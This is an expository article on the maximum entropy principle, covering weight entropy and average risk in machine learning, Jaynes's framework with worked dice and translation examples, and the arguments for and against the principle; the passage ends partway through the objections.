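# The maximum entropy principle in learning: average risk, weight entropy and Jaynes's framework

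## Distributions over hypotheses, risk and entropy

The maximum entropy principle is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when many are consistent with the available information. It selects the one with the largest entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The physicist E. T. Jaynes stated the principle in 1957 for statistical mechanics. It also applies to machine learning, where an algorithm usually returns one predictor but can instead return a probability distribution over many. Among the distributions whose predictors fit the training data well enough on average, the principle selects the one with the largest entropy.

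### Hypotheses, loss and risk

A hypothesis is one candidate predictor. Suppose a learner must predict taxi fares in euros from the distance $x_1$ in kilometres and the duration $x_2$ in minutes, using only predictors of the form $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Each pair of weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ is one hypothesis. The pair (2, 0) predicts two euros per kilometre regardless of duration, while (0, 2) predicts two euros per minute regardless of distance. A neural network has thousands or billions of weights instead of two, but each complete setting $w$ of all the weights is still one hypothesis.

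A loss function scores a single prediction against what happened. The taxi example uses squared loss, the square of the difference between predicted and actual fare. The training risk $L(w)$, which many papers call the empirical risk, is the average loss of hypothesis $w$ over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $h_w(x_i)$ is the prediction for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the loss. Suppose the training data are three night-time trips on an empty road: 1 km in 1 minute for 3 euros, 2 km in 2 minutes for 5 euros, and 3 km in 3 minutes for 5 euros. Hypothesis (2, 0) predicts 2, 4 and 6 euros, which is off by one euro each time, so its training risk is 1.

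The true risk is the average loss on new data from the same source, in this case further night-time trips. A learner has only a sample of that source, so it cannot compute the true risk exactly, and practitioners estimate it on examples held out of training. True risk is often higher than training risk because the learner chose its weights to fit the sample. If night fares scatter around two euros a kilometre with a variance of 1.5, hypothesis (2, 0) has a true risk of 1.5.

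### Why keep more than one hypothesis

On the three night trips, distance in kilometres and duration in minutes are the same number. Every hypothesis with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ therefore makes the same predictions there and has a training risk of 1, the lowest possible for hypotheses of this form. More night trips would not help to choose among them, because their true risks are also equal. But for a 1 km trip that lasts 10 minutes in a traffic jam, hypothesis (2, 0) predicts 2 euros, (1, 1) predicts 11 and (0, 2) predicts 20. A learner that returns one of them makes a choice that its data did not support, and its output does not show this.

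Neural networks behave in much the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on held-out ImageNet photos, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on average two of them gave different labels to 16% of those photos. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the average disagreement was 51%. Part of that increase comes from the choice of classes. On ImageNet photos from the 113 classes that the two collections share, disagreement was already 24.5%, so on the same classes it roughly doubled. Accuracy on ObjectNet was also only about 26%, which leaves more room for disagreement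 because two networks can both be wrong and still choose different labels.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses a definition closer to the taxi problem, based on the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data.

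Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and kept those whose accuracy was within a small tolerance (at most three percentage points) of the best in the pool. They then counted the test images on which at least two of the remaining networks disagreed. The share reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures. These figures are not comparable with the pairwise ones above, because one dissenter among up to 100 networks is enough to count an image.

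*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) treats the disagreement as a defect, since people in high-stakes settings want consistent predictions, and proposes ways to reconcile the models in the "Rashomon set", the set of models with similar accuracy. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the disagreement as information. It calls hypotheses with low training risk "consistent" and uses the diversity of their predictions at an input to measure how uncertain the learner should be there. All consistent taxi hypotheses agree on the night trips, but in the traffic jam their predictions range from 2 to 20 euros and beyond, which fairly reflects what the data leave undetermined.

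Using the disagreement requires keeping many hypotheses, and a probability distribution $q$ over the weights is a convenient way to do it. To predict, the learner draws several settings of $w$ from $q$ and compares their outputs. The average risk of $q$, written $E_q[L]$, is the training risk averaged over hypotheses with the probabilities $q$ assigns. If $q$ puts 90% on (1, 1), whose training risk is 1, and 10% on (3, 0), whose training risk is 5.67, the average risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5.67 = 1.47. This differs from the risk of the averaged prediction. If $q$ puts half on (1, 0) and half on (3, 0), the average risk is 5.67, but averaging their predictions gives the prediction of (2, 0), whose risk is 1.

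### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on how spread out $q$ is. Claude Shannon defined it for communication engineering in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

the average of $-\log p$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has entropy log 2 = 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.325, since its outcome is easier to guess. A uniform choice among four options has log 4 = 1.386, exactly twice the fair coin, as it should be, because two fair tosses pick one of four.

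Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, reaches its maximum of log $n$ when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely, and rises with any shift of probability that makes two outcomes more nearly equal. Shannon also proved that the formula is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and it gives the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 illustrate the last requirement. Their entropy is 1.011, and a fair toss (0.693), followed half the time by a 2/3–1/3 choice (0.637), also gives 0.693 + 0.318 = 1.011.

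Weights are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral, $H(q) = -\int q(w)\log q(w)\,dw$, the differential entropy. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ it equals

$$H = \log\!\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\big).$$

A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ has an entropy of 1.419 nats, and one with $\sigma = 0.1$ has an entropy of −0.884 nats. The sign changes at $\sigma \approx 0.242$. A uniform distribution over a region of volume one has zero entropy, so more concentrated distributions have negative entropy. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the entropy falls without limit. The zero point also depends on the units. Expressing the same weight in thousandths adds log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats to the entropy of every distribution, which preserves their ranking, but a nonlinear rescaling of the weights can change it.

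When weights are independent, their entropies add, so the total gets large in a large network. Doubling the standard deviation of each of a million independent weights adds about 693,000 nats, while the network's training risk is typically around 1 or below.

### Relative entropy

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a distribution $q$ with a reference $m$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = E_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{m}\right].$$

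The 90/10 coin has a relative entropy of 0.368 with respect to the fair coin, which is log 2 minus the 90/10 coin's entropy (0.693 − 0.325). In general, relative entropy with respect to a uniform distribution over $n$ options is log $n$ minus entropy, so maximising entropy minimises this relative entropy. Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions, so the fair coin has a different relative entropy, 0.511, with respect to the 90/10 coin.

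Balsubramani (2024), in *Entropy, concentration, and learning*, retraces Ludwig Boltzmann's 1877 calculation that the probability of $n$ draws from $m$ having frequencies $q$ is $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|m)}$, up to a smaller correction. For 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the exponent is −36.8, which gives about $10^{-16}$. The exact probability is about $1.4 \times 10^{-17}$.

If $q$ and $m$ are both probability distributions, relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, then drop the condition that $m$ be a probability distribution. The reference $m$ can then be the uniform measure on the real line, whose total mass is infinite. In that case relative entropy equals minus the differential entropy, so it can be negative, and a value of zero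 no longer means that $q$ and $m$ are the same. Up to sign, plain entropy is therefore relative entropy with a uniform reference that usually goes unmentioned.

### The objective

With these definitions the learning problem fits on one line. Choose the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$E_q[L] - \lambda H(q),$$

where the trade-off parameter $\lambda > 0$ sets how much average training risk one nat of entropy is worth. The first term on its own would pull all the probability onto the hypotheses with the lowest training risk. The second on its own would spread the probability evenly over every setting of the weights, good or bad.

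The taxi example illustrates the two terms when the learner is restricted to four hypotheses: (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), each with training risk 1, and (3, 0), with training risk 5.67.

| Distribution $q$ | Average training risk | Entropy (nats) | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% on (1, 1), 10% on (3, 0) | 1.47 | 0.33 | 1.14 | −0.16 |
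| Equal shares on the three good ones | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 | −4.49 |
| Equal shares on all four | 2.17 | 1.39 | 0.78 | −4.76 |

Spreading probability over hypotheses with equal training risk raises the entropy without changing the average risk, so the third row beats the first at either value of λ. Including the bad hypothesis raises the average risk, and the extra entropy outweighs this increase at λ = 5 but not at λ = 1. None of the four rows is the exact minimiser, which is a Gibbs distribution. In a Gibbs distribution, a hypothesis's probability falls exponentially as its training risk rises.

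### Entropy of weights and entropy of predictions

"Maximum entropy" also has an older, more common use in machine learning that is easy to confuse with this one. In the objective above, $H(q)$ is weight entropy, which measures how widely the learner spreads its probability over settings of the weights. A classifier also assigns each input a probability distribution over labels, and that distribution has its own entropy. If a spam filter gives a message a 50% chance of being spam, its prediction entropy for that message is 0.693 nats; at 90%, it is 0.325 nats.

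The modelling method called "MaxEnt" maximises entropy over data or labels. In Balsubramani's account, the modeller measures the averages of chosen features on the data, then finds the distribution over outcomes that matches those averages while staying as close as possible to a prior. If the prior is uniform, this is the matching distribution with the highest entropy. Logistic regression is a well-known instance. MaxEnt produces one setting of the model's weights, whereas maximising weight entropy produces a distribution over settings.

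De Mathelin and colleagues use both quantities, at different stages. Their method, MaxWEnt (Maximum Weight Entropy), raises weight entropy during training. To score uncertainty on a new input in a classification task, they draw a set of networks, average the predicted probabilities and compute the entropy of that average. The score is the same whether all the networks predict 50% or half predict 0% and half predict 100%, because the average is 50% in both cases.

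High weight entropy does not by itself produce varied predictions. Renumbering the hidden neurons in a layer, along with their weights, gives a different $w$ that computes the same function. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! such renumberings, and spreading a distribution evenly over them can add up to log(100!) ≈ 364 nats of entropy without changing any prediction.

Experiments by Apicella and colleagues support the same conclusion with a cruder measure, the number of networks in a pool that come close to the best one. On tabular data, changing only the order of the training examples mostly gave more near-best networks than changing the random initial weights, but the networks from reordering disagreed with each other less.

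## Jaynes's principle and how it developed

The principle of indifference is the oldest rule for assigning probabilities without frequency data. It gives the possible outcomes equal probabilities if nothing distinguishes them. Most writers credit it to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, but Longwood University's *The Principle of Indifference* traces the first version to Jacques Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* of 1713, a century before the Laplace essay usually cited. The rule gives each face of an unexamined die a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the die's average throw was 4.5, the rule can't tell us the new probabilities, because equal probabilities imply an average of 3.5 and infinitely many unequal assignments imply 4.5.

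### Boltzmann and Gibbs

Nineteenth-century physicists had the same difficulty with gases, because they could measure the total energy but not the energy of each molecule. Ludwig Boltzmann dealt with this by counting arrangements. Suppose three molecules share three units of energy, each holding a whole number of units. One molecule can hold all three (3 arrangements), the molecules can hold two, one and none (6 arrangements), or each can hold one (1 arrangement). If all ten arrangements are equally likely, a given molecule holds 0, 1, 2 or 3 units with probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. With very many molecules the decline becomes exponential, giving the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state with energy $E$ is proportional to $\exp(-E/kT)$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant.

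The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs reached the same form in 1902 by another route. He considered probability distributions over the states of a whole system and, for a given average energy, chose the one that minimises the average of log-probability. Since entropy is minus that average, he was maximising entropy. Jaynes (1968) writes in *Prior Probabilities* that Gibbs never clearly explained why he chose this function, and that physicists argued about the justification for sixty years.

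By 1900 it was also clear that the method, combined with classical mechanics, gave wrong heat capacities. Real systems always had lower entropy than predicted because energy comes in discrete levels, as Planck, Einstein, Debye and Bohr worked out over the following decades. In hindsight, discreteness can be read as a constraint that the calculation had omitted, although Planck was not thinking about constraints on an inference. An additional constraint can only lower the maximum entropy. Jaynes concluded that the principle is most useful where its predictions fail, because a persistent failure is evidence of a missing constraint.

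### The two papers of 1957

Shannon's uniqueness theorem of 1948 supplied the reason Gibbs had not given, since its requirements do not involve molecules or energy. Jaynes, who took his doctorate in physics at Princeton in 1950 and then worked at Stanford, saw what this meant for physics. According to a note in the 1989 reprint of *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I*, the paper began in 1951 as a private communication meant to interest the physicist George Uhlenbeck in information theory.

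In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed as a general rule that one should use the distribution with the largest entropy among those that agree with the available information. He called this distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The usual formulas of statistical mechanics then follow without further physical assumptions such as ergodicity, on which physicists had relied and which holds that an isolated system eventually passes through all the states its energy allows. Jaynes needed only a correct list of the system's states and their energies, and he treated everything else as inference from incomplete information. Even if the results disagreed with experiment, he argued, they were still the best estimates that the information allowed.

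*Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary on the paper, credits it with showing that the entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs and the entropy of Shannon follow from the same logic. The second paper, which Penfield (2003) lists under October 1957, extended the treatment to quantum systems. The work also made the principle usable outside physics, by anyone who knew some averages of an unknown quantity.

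### The rule and its exponential solution

Let a quantity $x$ take one of the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and suppose the information consists of the averages $F_1, \dots, F_m$ of $m$ functions $f_1, \dots, f_m$. The task is to maximise

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad \sum_i p_i f_k(x_i) = F_k .$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective with its own multiplier, here $\alpha$ for the first and $\beta_k$ for the others. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives

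$$-\log p_i - 1 + \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(x_i) = 0 .$$

So $\log p_i$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the functions, and

$$p_i = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \beta_k f_k(x_i)\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_i \exp\Big(\sum_k \beta_k f_k(x_i)\Big).$$

The normalising sum $Z$ is the partition function of physics. The multipliers must satisfy $F_k = \partial \log Z / \partial \beta_k$ so that the distribution reproduces the known averages. If energy is the only function whose average is known, the solution is the Boltzmann distribution, and the multiplier is $-1/kT$.

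To confirm that this is the maximum, let $q$ be any other distribution with the same averages. Because $\log p_i$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $f_k$, its average is the same under $q$ as under $p$. So $H(p) - H(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is positive because $q$ differs from $p$.

With no constraints beyond normalisation, the solution is uniform, so the principle of indifference is a special case. A constraint that the others already imply gets a multiplier of zero and changes nothing, so the user doesn't need to check whether pieces of information overlap. Contradictory constraints have no solution. For continuous quantities, where the answer also depends on a reference measure, a known average for a non-negative quantity gives an exponential distribution, and a known mean and variance give a Gaussian.

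### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes's best-known illustration comes from lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, published in 1963. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* describes a die that has been thrown many times, with an average of 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected of an honest die. Given only this average, the problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

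There is one constraint, with $f(x) = x$ and $F = 4.5$, so the solution has the form $p_i = e^{\beta i}/Z$. The multiplier must satisfy

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^6 i\,e^{\beta i}}{\sum_{i=1}^6 e^{\beta i}} = 4.5 .$$

No simple formula gives $\beta$, but a numerical search finds it quickly. At $\beta = 0$ the average is 3.5, and it rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of a fair throw, 2.917. The average must rise by 1 to reach 4.5, so a first guess is $\beta$ = 1/2.917 = 0.343, which gives an average of 4.43. Raising $\beta$ to 0.371 gives 4.50. Each additional spot then multiplies the probability by $e^{0.371} = 1.449$, so a six is 6.4 times as likely as a one.

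The table compares the solution with three other distributions that also average 4.5.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares on 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.386 |
| All the excess on the six | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 1.498 |
| Straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
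| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |

A fair die has an entropy of log 6 = 1.792 nats, so learning the average lowers the maximum entropy by 0.178 nats. The distribution in the first row gives ones and twos zero probability, although the reported average doesn't rule them out. The straight-line rule comes within 0.02 nats of the maximum but makes a one less than half as likely as the exponential form does. It also fails for averages above 4.67, where it would give a one a negative probability. The exponential form always gives positive probabilities and works for any average strictly between 1 and 6.

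The six probabilities are a prediction for the next throw based only on the average, not a measurement of the die. A die that lands on six half the time and on the other faces equally often would have the same average, and more information about the throws would change the probabilities. Jaynes's concentration theorem and much of the criticism of the principle concern how closely the long-run frequencies should resemble the maximum entropy solution.

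### Testable information

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes said that the rule can use testable information. Information about a quantity is testable if there is a procedure that determines, for any proposed distribution, whether the distribution agrees with it. "θ is less than 6" is testable, and so is "there is at least a 90 percent probability that θ exceeds 10". His example of information that is not testable is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100. This is relevant if Jones has good judgement, but nobody can check a distribution against it.

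An inequality such as the 90% statement sets a limit, whereas a known average fixes an exact value. The inequality changes the maximum entropy distribution only if the uniform distribution violates it. Suppose θ is a whole number from 1 to 20. The uniform distribution gives only a 50% chance that θ exceeds 10, which violates the constraint. The maximum entropy distribution moves just enough probability to satisfy it, putting 9% on each number from 11 to 20 and 1% on each from 1 to 10. If the required probability were only 40%, the uniform distribution would already satisfy the constraint and remain the answer. A limit on average training risk, $E_q[L] \le \tau$, is testable in the same way, because we can compute the average risk of a proposed $q$ and compare it with $\tau$.

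Jaynes's worked example in the 1968 paper is an impurity atom that can occupy any of many evenly spaced sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that $\cos(kx)$, where $x$ is the atom's position, averaged 0.3 in earlier cases. The maximum entropy distribution is then proportional to $\exp(0.63\cos kx)$. Jaynes used it to estimate $\sin^2(kx)$, which determines how likely the atom is to reflect a neutron. The estimate is 0.48, close to the 0.50 that a uniform distribution gives, and its standard deviation is 0.35. If the measured average had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12. A weak constraint gives a wide distribution, which shows that the prediction is unreliable. Statistical mechanics makes precise predictions because a macroscopic system has an enormous number of microscopic states, so the distributions of the quantities that interest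 physicists are extremely narrow, typically with relative widths of about $10^{-12}$.

In the same example, the maximum entropy distribution serves as a prior, a distribution that describes what is known before new data arrive. If an experimenter then fires neutrons at the crystal and counts the reflections, Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the counts. Jaynes thus used maximum entropy to convert testable information into a prior, and Bayes' theorem to update it.

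The paper also derived standard probability models from the principle. Suppose the only information about $n$ trials is that the expected number of successes is $np$. Maximising the entropy of the distribution over all $2^n$ sequences of successes and failures then gives independent trials, each with success probability $p$. The trials are independent because the information includes nothing about correlations between them. If the average frequencies of adjacent pairs of outcomes are also known, the solution for long sequences is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each outcome depends only on the one before it.

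### Wolf's dice

According to Williamson's (2024) history of the principle, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, researchers applied it widely in the two decades after 1957, and Jaynes reviewed its status in 1978 in "Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?". Jaynes's paper used real dice instead of the imaginary Brandeis die. The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf had rolled these two dice 20,000 times in the mid-nineteenth century and recorded every outcome, as *Wolf's Dice* recounts.

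Wolf's white die was clearly biased. It landed on six 3,932 times, about eleven standard deviations more than the 3,333 expected of a fair die. Jaynes proposed two physical defects that could account for the frequencies. The first is that the maker hollowed out the spots, which makes the six side lightest and shifts the centre of gravity towards the one. This tilts the probabilities in proportion to the number of spots, so it calls for a constraint on the average throw, which was 3.598. The second is an error in the shape. A craftsman can easily cut two dimensions of a cube to the same size, but matching the third is harder. If the die was slightly too long between the three and four faces, those faces would come up less often, so the combined frequency of threes and fours (28.7%) becomes a second constraint.

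| Face | Wolf's count | Fair die | Average throw only | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,621 | 3,852 |
| Chi-squared | | 271 | 199 | 9.4 |

Chi-squared adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, so a lower number means a better fit. Constraining only the average throw leaves most of the misfit, because the resulting distribution predicts more threes and fours than ones and twos, and Wolf recorded the opposite. Adding the shape constraint removes nearly all of it. The remaining 9.4 is still somewhat high, since chance would produce a value that large only about one time in forty if the two constraints accounted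 for all of the die's bias.

The example shows how Jaynes intended the principle to be used when its prediction fails. The misfit after the first constraint points to threes and fours, which suggests what to look for next. But the drop from 271 to 9.4 is weaker evidence for the physical account than it seems, because five independent constraints would fit any six frequencies perfectly, and Jaynes chose these two after seeing the data. Measuring the die with callipers would have tested its shape better.

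### Probability as a description of knowledge

For Jaynes, a probability describes a state of knowledge, not a physical property of a die or a gas. He also wanted probabilities to be objective, meaning that two people with the same information should assign the same ones. *Prior Probabilities* contrasts this with two rival positions. Orthodox statisticians of the time accepted prior probabilities only where they rested on frequency data. The "personalistic" school of L. J. Savage accepted them everywhere but allowed reasonable people with identical information to disagree, a position Jaynes thought belonged to psychology.

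Jaynes called treating probabilities as properties of the world the "mind projection fallacy", and *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes, 1990) illustrated it with counts of random events. If a detector registers particles at a known average rate of 10 an hour, the best estimate for the first hour is 10. If we then learn that it registered 30 particles in the first two hours, the best estimate for the first hour becomes 15, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The rate is the physical cause of the counts and the total is not, but once the total is known, the rate is irrelevant to the estimate. Jaynes concluded that a probability expresses a logical connection between pieces of information, which need not follow the direction of cause and effect.

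The same view runs through Jaynes's textbook, *Probability Theory*, which he began in the 1950s and left unfinished when he died in 1998. His colleague G. Larry Bretthorst edited it, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2003. In the preface, Jaynes (1995) builds on a theorem of the physicist R. T. Cox, which shows that if degrees of plausibility are real numbers and meet a few consistency requirements, the only rules for reasoning with them are the ordinary rules of probability. Those rules derive some probabilities from others but don't supply the initial ones. Jaynes considered the principles for assigning probabilities from incomplete information to be half of the probability theory that applications need, and he complained that the standard axioms omit them. The maximum entropy principle is one of these. *Honesty in Inference*, a review of the book in American Scientist, notes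 that Jaynes gave the principle surprisingly little space and describes it as a corollary of a more basic demand for honesty in inference.

On this view, a distribution $q$ over a network's weights describes what the available information leaves uncertain about them. It does not mean that the weights are physically random or that a physical process sampled them from $q$.

### Maximum entropy models of predictions

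Machine learning researchers first used the principle on a large scale for a different purpose. At IBM, Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra applied it to the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (1996). The paper noted that computers had only recently become powerful enough for the idea to be widely used.

Its opening example is the translation of the English word "in" into French. Suppose an expert translator always chooses among "dans", "en", "à", "au cours de" and "pendant". With no further information, the maximum entropy model gives each phrase 20%. If a sample shows that the translator picks "dans" or "en" 30% of the time, the model gives those two phrases 15% each and the other three 23.3% each. If the translator also picks "dans" or "à" half the time, splitting evenly no longer works, because "dans" belongs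 to both pairs. Berger and colleagues leave this case to the reader. The general solution gives "dans" a weight of $e^{\beta_1+\beta_2}$, "en" a weight of $e^{\beta_1}$, "à" a weight of $e^{\beta_2}$, and the last two phrases a weight of 1. Solving for the multipliers gives "dans" 18.6%, "en" 11.4%, "à" 31.4%, and "au cours de" and "pendant" 19.3% each.

A useful translator also takes the surrounding words into account. The constraints therefore involve features, functions $f_i(x, y)$ of the context $x$ and the output $y$ that equal 1 when some condition holds and 0 otherwise. One feature might equal 1 when the next English word is "April" and the translation is "en". The constraint requires the model to produce each feature as often, on average, as it occurs in the training sample. Among the models that satisfy all the constraints, the principle selects the one with the largest conditional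 entropy, which is the entropy of the output given the context, averaged over the contexts in the sample. The solution is the exponential form again, with a separate normalising sum for each context:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i f_i(x, y)\Big).$$

Berger and colleagues also explain why this model is practical to train. The multipliers that satisfy the constraints are those that maximise the likelihood of the training sample among all models of this exponential form. An algorithm can therefore train the model without explicit constraints, by adjusting the $\beta_i$, which are the model's weights, to make the observed translations as probable as possible. The log-likelihood is a concave function of the multipliers, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum.

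The principle does not determine which features to use, and a realistic problem has thousands or millions of candidates, so Berger and colleagues needed a separate method for selecting them. The constraints also treat averages from a finite sample as exact. If the sample contains no case where "pendant" translates "in" before "April", a feature for that combination has an average of zero. The model can match that average only in the limit as the feature's multiplier goes to minus infinity, which gives the translation zero probability in that context because one sample did not contain it.

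## Arguments for maximising entropy, and objections

Many probability distributions over a die's faces have an average of 4.5, so preferring the exponential one to the straight-line one needs a reason. Supporters of the principle have offered three. Jaynes counted the sequences of throws that agree with the average, John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the rule from consistency requirements, and Flemming Topsøe showed that it limits a forecaster's worst-case loss. Most of the objections come from comparing the rule with conditioning, the standard way to update probabilities on an observed event by Bayes' theorem.

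### Counting sequences

For $N$ throws of a die, the number of sequences that have given frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_6$ is

$$\frac{N!}{(Nf_1)!\cdots(Nf_6)!} \approx e^{N H(f)},$$

up to a factor that changes much more slowly with $N$ than the exponential. A small difference in entropy therefore becomes a huge difference in the number of sequences. Suppose 1,000 throws average 4.5. The counts could be 100 for each of the faces one to five and 500 for the six, with an entropy of 1.498. They could also be 54, 79, 114, 166, 240 and 347, which is as close to the maximum entropy probabilities as whole numbers allow, with an entropy of 1.614. About $10^{50}$ times as many sequences have the second set of counts as the first.

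Jaynes's *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, written in 1979, turned this comparison into a theorem. Take an experiment with $n$ possible outcomes, repeat it $N$ times, and impose $m$ independent constraints on the averages. Among all the sequences that meet the constraints, the quantity

$$2N\,(H_{\max} - H(f))$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $n - m - 1$ degrees of freedom, to an approximation that improves as $N$ grows. For the die there are 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and 95% of that chi-squared distribution lies below 9.49. So 95% of the sequences of 1,000 throws that average 4.5 have an entropy within 9.49/2,000 = 0.0047 of the maximum, between 1.609 and 1.614. All but one in 10,000 have an entropy above 1.601. In terms of faces, about 95% of the sequences contain between 327 and 368 sixes.

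The theorem is a limit result, so a user with a finite number of throws cannot tell from it how accurate the approximation is. In *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011) calculated how many trials are enough for any chosen accuracy. They also let the constraints hold approximately, since, for example, an odd number of throws cannot average exactly 4.5. Concentration is visible even with few trials. If five balls go into three bins, 150 of the 243 possible assignments put at least one ball in every bin.

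We can't infer how a particular die behaves from counting alone. To get from "most sequences" to "most probably", we have to assume that all sequences were equally probable before we learned the average, which means assuming a fair die and independent throws. But a fair die would almost never average 4.5 over 1,000 throws, since that is more than 18 standard deviations from the expected 3.5. Anyone told of such an average would conclude that the die was loaded, and we can't show by counting that loading follows an exponential pattern.

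Wolf's white die shows how far off the assumption can be. If the average is the only constraint, the theorem implies that $2N(H_{\max} - H)$ should be below 9.49 in 95% of cases, and that the probability of a value as large as 200 is less than one in $10^{40}$. Wolf's 20,000 throws give about 200. Jaynes, however, claimed only that the maximum entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly likely if the calculation includes every constraint that operates in the experiment.

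Adding a constraint can also rule out nearly all of the sequences that the theorem had counted as typical. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, illustrates this with the same die. If we learn that the four and the five each come up half the time, the average is still 4.5, but almost none of those sequences fit the new constraint. Grünwald also strengthened the conditional limit theorem, a related result by Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover (1981). According to the original theorem, if the throws are independent and we know the average of a run, the probabilities for a single throw in that run converge to the maximum entropy ones as the run gets longer. In Grünwald's version the same holds for a block of throws, provided the block's share of the run shrinks to zero.

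### Consistency requirements

Shore and Johnson (1980) avoided frequencies altogether. They considered any method that takes a prior distribution and some known expected values and returns a new distribution, and asked what such a method must do to be consistent. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, summarise the four axioms:

- Uniqueness: the same prior and the same information always give one result.
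- Coordinate invariance: the result does not depend on arbitrary choices of coordinates, such as measuring a length on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale.
- System independence: for independent systems, treating them separately or jointly gives the same result.
- Subset independence: if the outcomes fall into separate groups, updating and then restricting attention to one group gives the same result as restricting attention first.

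Shore and Johnson concluded that minimising relative entropy with respect to the prior is the only method that satisfies all four of their consistency axioms. With a uniform prior, this is the maximum entropy principle.

Jos Uffink's *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) argues that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The problem is the assumption of system independence. Suppose two coins each land heads with probability 0.6 and we know nothing about how they are related. Maximising Shannon's entropy makes them independent, so both land heads with probability 0.36. Maximising a different measure of spread, $-\log \sum p^2$, which is one of the Rényi entropies, gives a probability of 0.35 instead, so the coins are slightly negatively correlated.

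Shore and Johnson's version of the axiom forbids the second answer. A weaker version applies only when we know that the coins are independent. The Rényi rule satisfies this version, because both rules give 0.36 once independence is part of the information. Uffink showed that all the Rényi entropies satisfy the reasonable part of the requirements. The stronger axiom therefore assumes that a learner who has no information about a correlation should believe there is none.

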